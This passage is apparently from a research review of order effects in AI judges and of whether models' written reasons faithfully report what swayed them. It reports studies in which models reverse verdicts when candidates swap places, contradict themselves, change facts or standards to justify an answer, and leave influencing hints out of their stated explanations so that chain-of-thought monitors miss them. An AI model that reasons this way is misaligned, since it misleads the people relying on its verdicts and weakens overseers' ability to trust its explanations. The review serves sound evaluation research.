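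Some of that rise is chance, since a judge with a weak preference is less consistent even when the order stays the same. The quality of the answers may also matter, because the hard set contains only answers by a capable model, while the easy set includes weak ones. Yin and colleagues found with résumés that which slot is favoured depends on how good the candidates are. Still, the increase is large and holds for all 13 models that Feng and colleagues tested, which is hard to explain unless the closeness of the candidates matters a good deal.

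The gap between the two candidates doesn't fully explain inconsistency, though. On mathematics questions, Claude 3 Haiku was inconsistent on 36.7% of the easy pairs and 29.2% of the hard ones.

### The same model on different tasks

Some leading models show almost no order effect when they judge chatbot answers. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found that the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the first answer was 0.2 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 12.5 points for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. These scores don't carry over to other tasks, so a buyer can't rely on a low score alone when choosing a model.

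The next table gives several results as net slot effects in percentage points. The MT-Bench column has no signs because Norman and colleagues report only the size of the lean. The two figures in the *LLMAdBench* column are for advertisements with and without a "sponsored" label, excluding ties. The figure for summaries is calculated on the assumption of 1,000 pairs.

| Model | Chatbot answers (Norman and colleagues) | Advertisement placement (*LLMAdBench*) | Legal arguments (Suttle and Lillis) | Summaries (Zhang and colleagues) |
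|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | not tested | −18 | about −79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | −17 and −18 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | −1 and −2 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | −26 and −29 | +3 | not tested |

On MT-Bench, GPT-5.4 has the largest lean of the four and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. With advertisements, GPT-5.4 has almost no lean, while Claude Opus 4.6 clearly leans towards the second slot. The studies differ in their prompts and settings as well as their tasks, so the table can't show what causes the change. Still, a model's lean on one task is a poor guide to its lean on another.

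*LLMAdBench* comes closer to isolating the task. The two versions in each pair contain the same answer and the same advertisement in different places, and eight models from 2025 and 2026 answered six questions about every pair. They failed the swap test 31.4% of the time on average, counting any change to or from a tie as a failure. With labelled advertisements, GPT-5.4 failed on 12.7% of pairs when asked which version read more smoothly, and on 51.6% when asked which advertisement people would be more likely to click. Only the question differed, since the model and the texts were the same. Perhaps the model could clearly distinguish the versions by smoothness but hardly at all by likely clicks.

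Extra reasoning doesn't reliably reduce flips either. In the legal study, raising GPT-5-nano's reasoning effort from minimal to medium cut its flip rate from 57.8% to 31.0%, but Qwen3-32B flipped more often with its thinking mode on (25.9% of trials) than off (19.8%).

### Ties, grades and forced choices

The answers a model is allowed to give affect what a swap test can detect. A model that must name a winner has to break ties, and if it does so by position, it will pick a different winner when the order is swapped. If ties are allowed, the same model can call the candidates equal in both orders and look consistent.

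For one question in *LLMAdBench*, models judge which version better preserves the usefulness of the answer. The answers are identical, so a tie is often sensible. With unlabelled advertisements, Gemini 3.1 Pro declared a tie on 91.1% of pairs and failed 12.3% of swaps, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro declared a tie on 37.9% and failed 56.1%. Tie rates don't fully explain the failure rates, because GPT-5.4 declared a tie on only 3% of pairs and failed 26.0% of swaps.

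A finer scale can reveal an effect that a simple choice would hide. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), judges compared each candidate with a fixed reference text on a scale from +2 (first much better) to −2 (second much better). Let q be the judge's preference for the candidate and b its bias towards whichever text comes first. The average score is q + b when the candidate comes first and −q + b when it comes second.

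For DeepSeek, q was −0.52 and b was −0.33. The average score was therefore −0.85 with the candidate first, which is close to "slightly better" for the reference text, and −0.19 with the candidate second, which only just favours the reference text. The paper describes this lean towards the second text as small, yet moving the reference text from second place to first removed over three quarters of its lead. Because the reference text was ahead on average in both orders, looking only at which text was ahead would not have revealed the effect of order.

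Comparing a text with itself would not have revealed the bias either, because DeepSeek judged two copies of the reference text to be a tie 95.8% of the time.

It is less clear whether asking for an explanation changes the flip rate. Zhang and colleagues asked for a single letter, and Suttle and Lillis asked for a reasoned decision, but the two studies also used different candidates and tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested in both and leaned much further toward one position when asked for a letter. This is consistent with the idea that writing out reasons makes a judge less sensitive to order, but several other explanations fit equally well.

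### Many flips and no average lean

When *LLMAdBench* asked which version was better overall, GPT-5.4 chose the first slot in 49.4% of verdicts with labelled advertisements and 49.0% with unlabelled ones. Yet swapping the order changed its verdict in 13.1% and 23.3% of cases, respectively. It almost never declared a tie on this question, so nearly all of these changes were flips from one version to the other. Flips towards the first slot and towards the second roughly cancelled out, which kept the overall split nearly even.

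This could come from the model's choices varying between identical runs, or from an order effect that favours the first position on some pairs and the second on others. Repeating runs in the same order would help tell these apart.

GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning is a more extreme case. It ruled for the first party in 51.3% of the legal trials, but reversing the parties changed the winner in 57.8%. Random variation in its verdicts can't by itself raise the expected flip rate above 50%, so the model may have favored whichever party came first in some cases and whichever came second in others. The evidence is weak, because the published percentages imply only about 116 trials, and a judge that tossed a coin would flip at least that often in about one in 17 experiments of that size.

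In more than half of GPT-5-nano's trials, the other side would have won if the two had swapped places. The model's near-zero lean would therefore badly mislead a party reading one of its decisions into thinking that the order of listing made no difference.

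## Audits of the reasons written in each order

Most swap tests record only which candidate a model picks, not the explanation the model gives. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) also read the explanations. Their candidates were designs for machine-learning experiments rather than job applicants. They had planted a flaw in one design of each pair, so they knew which was better.

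### Pairs with one planted flaw

The designs come from 981 papers that leading machine-learning conferences had selected for talks or special mention. For each pair, language models wrote up an experiment from one of the papers and then made a copy with a single flaw in its method. A flawed copy might call for tuning a system on the same data that later tests it, which makes the results look better than they are. The typical design is about 1,050 words long, and the typical flaw changes 2% of the text. The models under test read the two designs, labelled A and B, and chose the one with the sounder method. They judged 1,858 pairs, each in both orders.

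Ebadian and colleagues report two kinds of accuracy. Per-order accuracy counts each verdict separately, so a model that is right in one order and wrong in the other gets half credit. Both-orders accuracy gives credit only when the model picks the original design both times. Random guessing would give 50% per-order accuracy and 25% both-orders accuracy.

A model flips on a pair when it is right in exactly one order. If B is the share of pairs it gets right in both orders and F is the share it flips on, then its per-order accuracy is B + F/2 and its both-orders accuracy is B, so its flip rate is twice the gap between the two accuracies. Claude Opus 4.6 had a per-order accuracy of about 66% and a both-orders accuracy of 43%, so it flipped on about 46% of pairs. The newer Opus 5 had a per-order accuracy between 86% and 88% and a both-orders accuracy of 77.9%, so it flipped on between 16% and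 20% of pairs.

Opus 4.6 picked the original design in both orders in 43% of pairs, and the flawed design in both orders in only about 10%. These rates would be equal if it had chosen by position alone, so the flaws affected its picks a good deal, even though nearly half of its picks changed when the designs swapped places.

These flip rates are probably higher than they would be on a random set of such pairs, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that some models had already solved in both orders. Each model also judged each order only once, so some flips are due to chance. Chance can't explain all of them, though, because when a model was right in only one order, it was usually the order with the original design first. This means the models tended to pick whichever design came first. Ebadian and colleagues suspect that reading the flawed design first distorts how a model then judges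 the original. A simple bias towards the first slot, or towards the label "A", would produce the same pattern.

Reviewers with graduate training in machine learning checked 210 pairs, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate from their verdicts that 86% of the planted flaws are real and serious enough to matter. In pairs with the other 14%, it is doubtful which design is better. A change of pick when the order is reversed still counts as a flip in those pairs, but it is less safe to call one of the two picks correct.

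### Opposite verdicts on the same design choice

One flawed design excluded certain failures when calculating win rates. The model wrote that this exclusion "raises a red flag" when the original design came first, but that it dealt with the problem "perfectly" when the original came second.

This is worse than the hospital case, where both explanations could be true, because here the model gave contradictory judgments of the same feature of the same design. Someone who read only one rationale would have no reason to suspect this. But Ebadian and colleagues selected this single example, and they don't report how often such reversals happen or whether repeated runs in the same order would also produce them.

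Self-contradiction is one of seven patterns they found in the reasoning behind wrong picks, though they again give no counts. Sometimes a model misremembered the published paper and credited the flawed design with matching it. Some models treated common practice as proof that a method was sound, repeated the flawed design's own justification for a choice, or mistook detail for rigour. Others applied a real principle where it didn't fit, or criticised both designs without working out which problem mattered most.

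Many of the merits cited in these cases are true. In one case, the model preferred a flawed design, whose captions leaked information that the system shouldn't have had, because it disclosed the leak. The design did disclose it, so a reader who checked only the facts would have accepted the rationale, even though disclosing the leak didn't fix it.

### Correct reasons for a pick that depends on order

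A model that picks the original design only when it comes first may just be picking whichever design comes first. Ebadian and colleagues tested for this in every case where a model was right in exactly one order. They gave Opus 4.7 a description of the planted flaw and that model's reasoning from the order it got right. Opus 4.7 gave full marks only if the reasoning identified the altered detail, what was wrong with it and why that did harm.

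| Model | Pairs right in exactly one order | Share of all 1,858 pairs | Reasoning with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 435 | 23% | 92.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 871 | 47% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 261 | 14% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 258 | 14% | 86.4% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 563 | 30% | 75.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 532 | 29% | 73.5% |

Across the 19 models in this test, 85.5% of the reasoning got full marks. Nearly all the rest identified the altered detail but explained the problem with it differently. Opus 4.7 graded its own reasoning highest, which looks suspicious, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded a sample of 160 cases and mostly agreed with its grades.

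In 801 pairs, or 43% of the set, Opus 4.6 gave a correct and relevant reason for its pick, then picked the other design when the order changed. The flaw it cited was present in both orders but settled the choice in only one. So a cited merit can be true and directly relevant even when the order decided whether it would prevail.

The test shows that the models could recognise the flaw and that they didn't fill their reasoning with irrelevant praise, but it can't show that recognising the flaw led to the pick. A model that settles on the first design and then looks for something wrong with the second would also score well. When the original comes first, that model searches the flawed design for faults, and the planted flaw is the obvious one to find because almost everything else is identical.

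Ebadian and colleagues report that models often noticed the relevant problem in the order they got wrong but then dismissed it. They base this on reading examples and did not grade that reasoning in the same way. An experiment on 896 hard pairs offers some support. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each chose correctly in both orders more often when told that one design contained a deliberate flaw, and more often still when told the type of flaw. The models apparently had the relevant knowledge but gave it too little weight when asked only which design was sounder.

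Also, the reasoning in this test was the thinking the models produced before answering, which users often don't see in full. A short rationale written for a reader might leave out the flaw.

### Effects of order when the pick stays the same

Order can affect a model's reasoning without changing its pick. Among pairs that a model got right in both orders, several models were less confident and thought for longer when the original design came second. The effect was strongest in the Opus models and visible in GPT-5.5, but much weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini reported high confidence on every pair, so its confidence can't be used to tell whether order affected it.

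When Ebadian and colleagues looked only at pairs where confidence stayed the same, Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and three other models still thought for longer with the original second, so longer thinking didn't always come with more doubt. Even when a model picks the same winner in both orders, it may not have reached that choice in the same way, and the merits it cites could differ as well.

Scoring each design alone avoids order effects but seems to make the flaws harder to detect. For 1,000 of the pairs, models rated each design separately three times, on a scale from 0 to 100. Opus 5 did best, giving the original a higher average score 68.8% of the time, with ties counting as half. All the models did worse than in direct comparisons, by 4 to 19 percentage points. The drop was smallest for Opus 4.6, whose accuracy in the comparisons had suffered most from order effects.

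The two methods also agreed only weakly on which pairs a model got right, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.26. When comparing candidates, a model may cite some strengths that it would not have identified by assessing each candidate separately. Roy and colleagues' hiring models did better when they scored each résumé on its own, but a missing qualification is easier to spot than a subtle fault in an experiment.

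### Facts and standards that change to fit an answer

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) found similar reversals in answers to factual questions. They asked 15 models questions such as "Is X north of Y?" and, separately, "Is Y north of X?". One answer should be yes and the other no. Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step.

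A pair of questions counted as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model generally leaned towards yes or no on that type of question, and its errors on the pair followed that lean. Of 4,834 pairs, 13.5% met these conditions for GPT-4o-mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget, all of which are now old models.

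In some pairs, the model changed its standard when the order was reversed. DeepSeek R1 usually denied that Carson City is north of Cape May County, and it always denied the reverse. Carson City lies at 39.16°N, and the model put the middle of the county at about 38.93°N and its northern tip at 39.3°N. It compared the city with the tip when denying that the city was further north, and with the middle when denying that the county was.

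In other pairs the model changed a fact. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered in all 25 runs that the film *Taal*, from 1999, came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*. In 23 of 25 runs it also answered that *Puratchikkaaran* came out later than *Taal*. It did this by giving *Puratchikkaaran* a release date before 1999 for one question and after 1999 for the other, such as 1990 and 2013.

Arcuschin and colleagues propose that models lean towards saying yes or no, rather than towards the candidate named first or second. The lean depends on the type of question, so a model might favour yes when asked whether one book is longer than another, and no when asked whether one town is further south than another. The two causes are hard to tell apart within a single pair of questions, because answering no both times means choosing the second-named town both times. The experiment is therefore better evidence about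 reasons than about order. It shows that a model can write a plausible argument for each of two contradictory answers, changing its facts or its standards as needed.

Arcuschin and colleagues discuss a rival explanation, that the wording of a question might change which facts a model recalls, and the model might then reason honestly from those facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet clearly couldn't recall when *Puratchikkaaran* came out, since it gave years ranging from 1987 to 2013 when asked directly with thinking turned on.

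Random errors in recall wouldn't so reliably put the film on whichever side of 1999 supports the model's answer, but errors influenced by the question's wording could. Faulty recall can't explain the pairs in which the model used the same facts and changed only its argument. For the median model, only the argument changed in 18% of unfaithful pairs, and only the facts changed in 52%. In one model, Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers could partly predict the lean toward an answer from internal activity before the reasoning began. Faulty recall could still explain many of the pairs in which the facts changed.

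Recall matters less with job applicants because the facts are in the CVs. The greater risk is that the model changes its standards, which is also harder to catch with applicants. A question about latitude has a correct answer, but two reasonable managers could disagree about whether a degree outweighs eight more years on the wards. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their method harder to apply to subjective judgments.

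### How to audit the reasons for one pair of applicants

To illustrate an audit, suppose the CVs of the hospital's two applicants also show that Reid manages 30 staff, while Novak manages 28 and took part in his hospital's move to electronic records.

The model picks Reid when her CV comes first and Novak when his does. When it picks Reid, it cites her twelve years of experience and her management of a large team, and calls Novak's four years limited. When it picks Novak, it cites his degree, his management of a large team and his leadership of the move to electronic records, and calls his four years solid. The auditor lists every cited merit and checks it against both CVs and both rationales.

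| Cited merit | Cited for | Is it true? | Does the rejected applicant share it? | Treatment in the other order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve years running wards | Reid | Yes | No, Novak has four | The model calls four years solid |
| Manages a large team | Both | Yes | Yes, 30 staff and 28 | Now a reason to pick the other applicant |
| Master's in nursing management | Novak | Yes | No | The model doesn't mention it |
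| Led the move to electronic records | Novak | No, he took part | No | The model doesn't mention it |

The auditor can check whether a merit is true by reading the CV. Here, the auditor finds one exaggeration. The other merits pass, as most merits cited by a capable model probably would.

Comparing the two CVs shows whether the rejected applicant also has the merit the model cited. Managing a large team is a good quality in a ward manager, but it can't explain why the model preferred one applicant when both do it. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applies a similar rule when grading LLM judges' rationales. A rationale can pass by naming a specific strength that the rejected answer lacks or has less of, and fails if it only calls the chosen answer better or more complete. The study doesn't use rationales from the swapped order, so it can't show whether the cited strengths change when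 the order does.

The weight of a merit is harder to check. An auditor can start by comparing how the model describes the same fact in each order. It described Novak's four years as limited in one order and solid in the other, much like the design choice it described as a red flag and then as perfect. But these descriptions show only the weight stated in the model's reasons. To measure how much a fact actually affects the choice, the auditor has to change the CVs and run the comparison many times.

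Suppose Novak wins 60% of runs when his CV is first and 10% when it is second. The auditor deletes his degree, and he now wins 27% from the first slot and 3% from the second. His odds fall from 3:2 to 3:8 in the first slot and from 1:9 to about 1:36 in the second. Both are a quarter of what they were, so on this scale the degree has the same weight in both orders. In percentage points, the degree seems to matter far more in the first slot, where his win rate drops by 33 points compared with 7 in the second, but his win rate in the second slot was only 10% to begin with.

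In this case order acts like a separate bonus. The rationale correctly includes the degree as something that helped Novak, but it omits the position of his CV, and he would probably have lost in the other position. Suppose instead that deleting the degree still cut his odds to a quarter when his CV was first but made no difference when it was second. Then order would be changing how much the degree counts. The rationale would describe the model's assessment with his CV first fairly well, but that assessment would depend on the order, which is irrelevant.

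In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured weight by varying the model's reasoning instead of deleting a line from the CV. They had a small model, Qwen3-8B, decide whether to interview an applicant for an IT job, and had it redo the rest of its reasoning from many different points. They defined a statement's weight as how much the chance of an interview changed once the model had made that statement.

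Statements that the applicant had held more senior jobs pushed the model strongly towards rejection. Statements that the applicant was bilingual often hurt the applicant too, apparently because being bilingual had nothing to do with the job. So a strength that appears in a model's reasoning may have counted against the applicant.

Macar and colleagues also changed the applicants' names to suggest a different race and gender. The names changed which statements the model tended to make, and on average those statements accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between applicants with Black women's names and those with white men's names. The order of two candidates could similarly change which merits the model mentions. Those merits would then contribute to its choice, and the rationale would leave out only why the model mentioned them. The experiment doesn't test this because it used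 one CV at a time.

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) takes a third approach and infers how much weight a model gives to different parts of a freelancer's profile from the scores it gives to many profiles. This works well for describing a model's general habits, but it can't show which merit decided a particular case.

An audit also needs repeated runs in the same order, because a model may cite different merits by chance just as it may pick a different applicant by chance. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, offer a rough measure of how much an explanation changes. They convert each explanation to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculate

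distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2,

which is 0 for explanations that point in the same direction and 1 for those that point in opposite directions. They use it where a misleading label left the verdict unchanged, to see whether the explanation moved anyway. An auditor could do the same with pairs that have a steady winner, comparing the average distance between swapped runs with the average between repeated runs. Tapwal and colleagues randomised the order of their texts and didn't study its effect. The measure also can't tell a new merit from a false one, so somebody would still have to read the rationales.

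None of these checks tests whether the rationale mentions the order. The rationales in *The Silent Judge* (2025) rarely mentioned cues that researchers had planted, so a rationale probably won't mention the order either.

### Almost no audits of hiring rationales

No published study seems to have audited the reasons real models write for their hiring decisions in each candidate order. Rozado didn't analyse the explanations his models wrote, but other studies have covered parts of the problem.

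In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) had 18 models compare CVs in both orders, with and without a rationale of two or three sentences. They were studying ethnic and gender bias, so they averaged the two orders and analysed the picks rather than the merits cited. Asking for a rationale didn't reliably make the picks fairer. On average, the picks were slightly further from an even split when the models gave a rationale, but the effect varied between models and wasn't statistically significant.

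In each pair of CVs, one was a copy of the other with an added section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. If the model picked the plain CV, any qualification it cited was also in the rejected one. An auditor could therefore count these shared merits without deciding which applicant was stronger.

The main prompt in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) also asks for a one- or two-sentence justification before the choice, and a reworded version warns the model against favouring the first candidate. By contrast, *On Psychology of AI* (2025) asked for quick answers without reasoning. Its two candidates had the same traits, listed in a different order, and Claude always refused to choose between them because they were the same.

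Roy and colleagues checked written justifications against résumés, but for one applicant at a time. They tested whether a model would change its decision when someone without authority told it to, or when a résumé contained hidden instructions. The decision changed in 93 of 2,191 comparisons, and in all 93 the justification had a new problem, such as contradicting the decision or the résumé. In one example, the model first wrote that an applicant didn't meet the requirements and then, with the same résumé, that the applicant did. When the decision stayed the same, new problems appeared in only 8 of 2,098 cases.

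Swapping the order of two qualified applicants might leave far fewer traces of this kind than ordering a model to shortlist an unqualified one. An unqualified applicant has few real merits for the model to cite. With two qualified applicants, the model can cite real merits for either, so its justification would pass a check against the résumé in both orders.

Fu and Shi (2025), in *You Are Rejected!*, read models' hiring recommendations by hand and judged them poor. For instance, GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat strongly recommended every candidate. But each recommendation was about a single completed personality questionnaire, so there was no pair of candidates whose order could be swapped.

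The résumés that Roy and colleagues wrote for their pairwise tests may be the best material for a first audit. They know which qualifications each résumé contains, so they could easily look up whether a cited merit is true and whether the other applicant shares it. The models would need to explain their picks in both orders, and someone would need to read the explanations.

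## Tests of whether models mention position when it changed the answer

To measure how often models leave a real influence out of their explanations, researchers usually ask a model the same question twice, the second time with a cue that points to one answer. They keep the cases where the model switched to that answer. The acknowledgement rate is the share of explanations in those cases that mention the cue. If a cue changes 200 answers and 50 of the explanations mention it, the rate is 25%.

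### Examples with the answer always in the same place

In an early test, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues preceded a multiple-choice question with worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that place but never mentioned the pattern in their explanations. When that option was wrong, the models still wrote detailed arguments for it. Biasing the prompts in this and other ways lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

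Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a similar test on three newer closed models, using 100 medical exam questions with five options each. Three solved examples came before each question. In the control condition, the examples' answers were at A, D and E. In the other two conditions, they were all at B. The correct answer to the new question was also at B in one of these two conditions and at a different letter in the other.

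| Model | Accuracy in the control condition | Accuracy with the correct option at B | Accuracy with the correct option elsewhere | Wrongly chose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 86% | 90% | 2% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 93% | 92% | 94% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 80% | 97% | 1% |

None of the explanations mentioned position, so Afolabi and colleagues report an acknowledgement rate of 0%. But the models wrongly chose B on only one or two questions in 100, and there was no net movement towards B. Because position had almost no effect on the answers, the 0% is very weak evidence about whether these models would mention such an effect if there were one.

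Gemini's results may include an effect in the opposite direction. Its score was 17 points lower when the correct option was at B than when it was elsewhere, a gap that chance would rarely produce with 100 questions. Gemini may have chosen B less often, either because of the examples or because of a bias it already had. Afolabi and colleagues compare each condition only with the control and call the changes negligible or small.

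The same kind of pattern had much more influence on harder questions. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which the models answered correctly only 7% to 31% of the time. The reasoning in the solved examples never named an option's letter, so the conditions differed only in where the correct answers were. Putting the correct answers in a consistent position changed 10% to 34% of the models' answers, depending on the model and the format.

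GPT-5 then read each model's reasoning, knowing which position to look for, and judged whether the pattern had influenced the answer. It detected this influence in an average of about 5% of the changed answers across six of the models, and in 75% for Grok 3 Mini. For the three Claude models, it could read only a summary of the reasoning, which might have left out a mention.

Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model that is mostly guessing won't always give the same answer twice. If a share c of the changes are due to chance, and the reasoning never mentions the pattern in those cases, the true acknowledgement rate is the measured rate divided by 1 − c. Even if half the changes were due to chance, a measured rate of 5% would mean a true rate of only 10%.

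### Written hints

Most later tests planted a written hint, such as a note that a professor favours option C. The best-known figures come from Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), who tested two reasoning models. Barez and colleagues report that in that study Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 open models and found higher acknowledgement rates, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests three possible reasons: more explicit hints, changes to the model, and the judge's broader definition of acknowledgement. Acknowledgement rates therefore depend a good deal on the hint and on how the judge defines acknowledgement.

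How often models mention a hint also depends on which text the researchers read. With a keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports the same split for hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answers. In 62.7% of the cases these hints influenced, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer. A recruiter who reads only a model's short rationale sees the equivalent of the final answer, not the private reasoning.

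Older models without this kind of reasoning probably acknowledge such influences less often. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested seven kinds of cue, including misleading worked examples. The reasoning models described the cues that influenced them much more reliably than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

Models may also be less likely to mention a hint that points to a good answer. When Afolabi and colleagues added the line "Hint: the correct answer is B", or another letter, Claude mentioned the hint in 51 of 100 runs where the hint was wrong and in none where it was right. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned it. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and under 2% of helpful ones. If this carries over to hiring, a model might be especially unlikely to mention order when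 both applicants are strong, because either choice is easy to defend.

Claude chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested about as often when it mentioned the hint (41 of 51 runs) as when it didn't (39 of 49).

### Labels on two competing texts

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges compare 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories, giving a brief reason each time. The researchers showed the judges made-up labels for the texts, for example dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, then swapped the labels without moving the texts.

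In comparisons of two stories, Claude 3 Haiku picked the first one 71 percentage points more often when that story had the newer date, and GPT-4o's picks moved by 16 points. Neither model mentioned dates in its reasons. Some judges mentioned dates more often when comparing factual answers. Qwen3-235B did so in 57% of its reasons, though exchanging the dates still moved its picks by 32 points.

These percentages cover every rationale, including those for verdicts that the label didn't change. If no rationale mentions the label, none of those for changed verdicts do either. But a rate above zero may not hold for the changed verdicts alone. For example, exchanging the dates changed Qwen3's verdict on at least 32% of pairs. If it changed exactly 32%, all or none of the rationales for those pairs could mention the label, so the acknowledgement rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

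A smaller study from the same group, *The Silent Judge*, may contain an untested order effect. GPT-4o compared the stories under four pairs of labels, with each pair assigned both ways round. Averaging the two assignments roughly cancels the effect of the labels, and on that average GPT-4o picked the first story 69% to 71% of the time for every pair. Either the first story was usually better or GPT-4o favoured the first position, and swapping the stories would have shown which. The researchers searched the rationales only for mentions of the labels, so they might have missed comments about order.

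### Searching for influences that models don't mention

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences on models' decisions without choosing them in advance. Seven models made yes-or-no decisions about job interviews, loans and university admissions. For each task, another model read 30 applications and proposed factors that might matter, such as gender or a formal tone. A model then wrote two versions of many applications, one that emphasised the factor and one that removed it or emphasised its opposite, and the model under test decided on both.

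The researchers used McNemar's test, which counts only the applications where the two decisions differ. Let n₁ be the number accepted only in the first version and n₂ the number accepted only in the second. If the factor has no effect, the two should be about equal, and the statistic

(n₁ − n₂)² / (n₁ + n₂)

should be small. Suppose a model approves 90 loans only in the first version and 50 only in the second. The statistic is 1,600/140 = 11.4, and chance would produce a value that large about 7 times in 10,000. Testing many factors gives chance more opportunities, so the researchers divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of factors. With 100 factors the threshold is 5 in 10,000, and this example would narrowly fail.

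They also discard any factor that the model cites in more than 30% of its explanations. They check this first on the original applications and then on the pairs where the decision changed. Repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as citing it, but dismissing it as irrelevant does. GPT-5-mini does the checking and matched human labels on 84% of a sample of 100 explanations. In most of its errors, it marked a citation where people had marked none, so the filter probably discards some factors it should keep.

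A factor that passes the filter can therefore still appear in some explanations. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions, and cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. This is similar to the reversals in the audits of reasons.

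In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans. These effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points.

The models in the study judged each application alone, so it doesn't cover the order of candidates. The method would adapt easily to a swap test, with the two orders as the two versions. McNemar's test would compare the number of pairs where the first slot won twice with the number where the second slot won twice. In the hospital clerk's invented results, these are 33 and 7, so the statistic is 26²/40 = 16.9, well above the 11.4 in the loan example. A reader could then check how many of the 80 rationales for those 40 pairs give order as a reason. Like the net slot effect, though, the test would miss order effects that cancel out.

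### A pattern in the prompt and a habit of the model

Three solved questions with the answer at B form a pattern that a model could detect in its prompt. A professor's opinion or a date is even easier to detect. The clerk's prompt contains only two CVs and a question, and one of the CVs has to come first. If the model tends to pick the first one, the prompt contains no evidence of that tendency, so the model would need information about its own behavior to report it.

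One of Young's cues resembles this situation, because it moved a wrong option to slot A without adding any hint to the question. The models switched to that option in 186 of 5,976 runs (3.1%), and some of those switches may be due to chance. Young left this cue out of the comparison of acknowledgement rates because it changed so few answers and because the keyword search had no added text to find, so its result could only be 0%.

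The tests with planted patterns are therefore only indirect evidence about slot preferences. A model that doesn't mention a pattern it could see seems unlikely to mention a slot preference it can't see. But a high acknowledgment rate for hints doesn't show that a model would mention a slot preference. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged 89.9% of the hints that changed its answers and might still never mention that it prefers the first CV.

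Duzan and Cooper Stickland also had models make everyday choices, such as which airline to fly with, after reading an irrelevant fact about one option. GPT-5 detected the fact's influence in only 12% of the changed choices. When the models had to piece the fact together from several statements, detection rose to 51%, since the steps tended to appear in the reasoning. Picking the first candidate requires no such steps, so this result also suggests that a slot preference would be hard to spot in a model's reasoning.

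A model might also fail to mention a cue because it couldn't interpret it, so *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) first checks that models can read the cues. Most models can easily identify which of two CVs came first, but they may be unable to detect that the order affected their choice. In that case, leaving it out isn't concealment, though the hospital director still doesn't learn that the order mattered.

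### Errors in counting mentions

Keyword searches are especially unreliable for order because the relevant words have many other uses. Afolabi and colleagues' detector counts phrases such as "option B", so it would count "option B is the safest treatment" as a mention of position but miss "the earlier answers were all B". It would also miss "I could not ignore that position B was always right", because it excludes sentences in which "not" comes before "position". The detector found no matches, so only missed mentions could have affected the result, and Afolabi and colleagues found none when they checked a sample by hand.

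In hiring decisions, the same detector would wrongly flag "because she has held a similar position". Searching for "first" would produce even more false positives, since many rationales refer to "the first candidate".

A mention of a cue also doesn't show that the model relied on it. Young counted acknowledgements in two ways. In the first, any explanation that matched certain phrases counted, and three LLM judges assessed the rest. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

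| Hint | Phrases, then three judges | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

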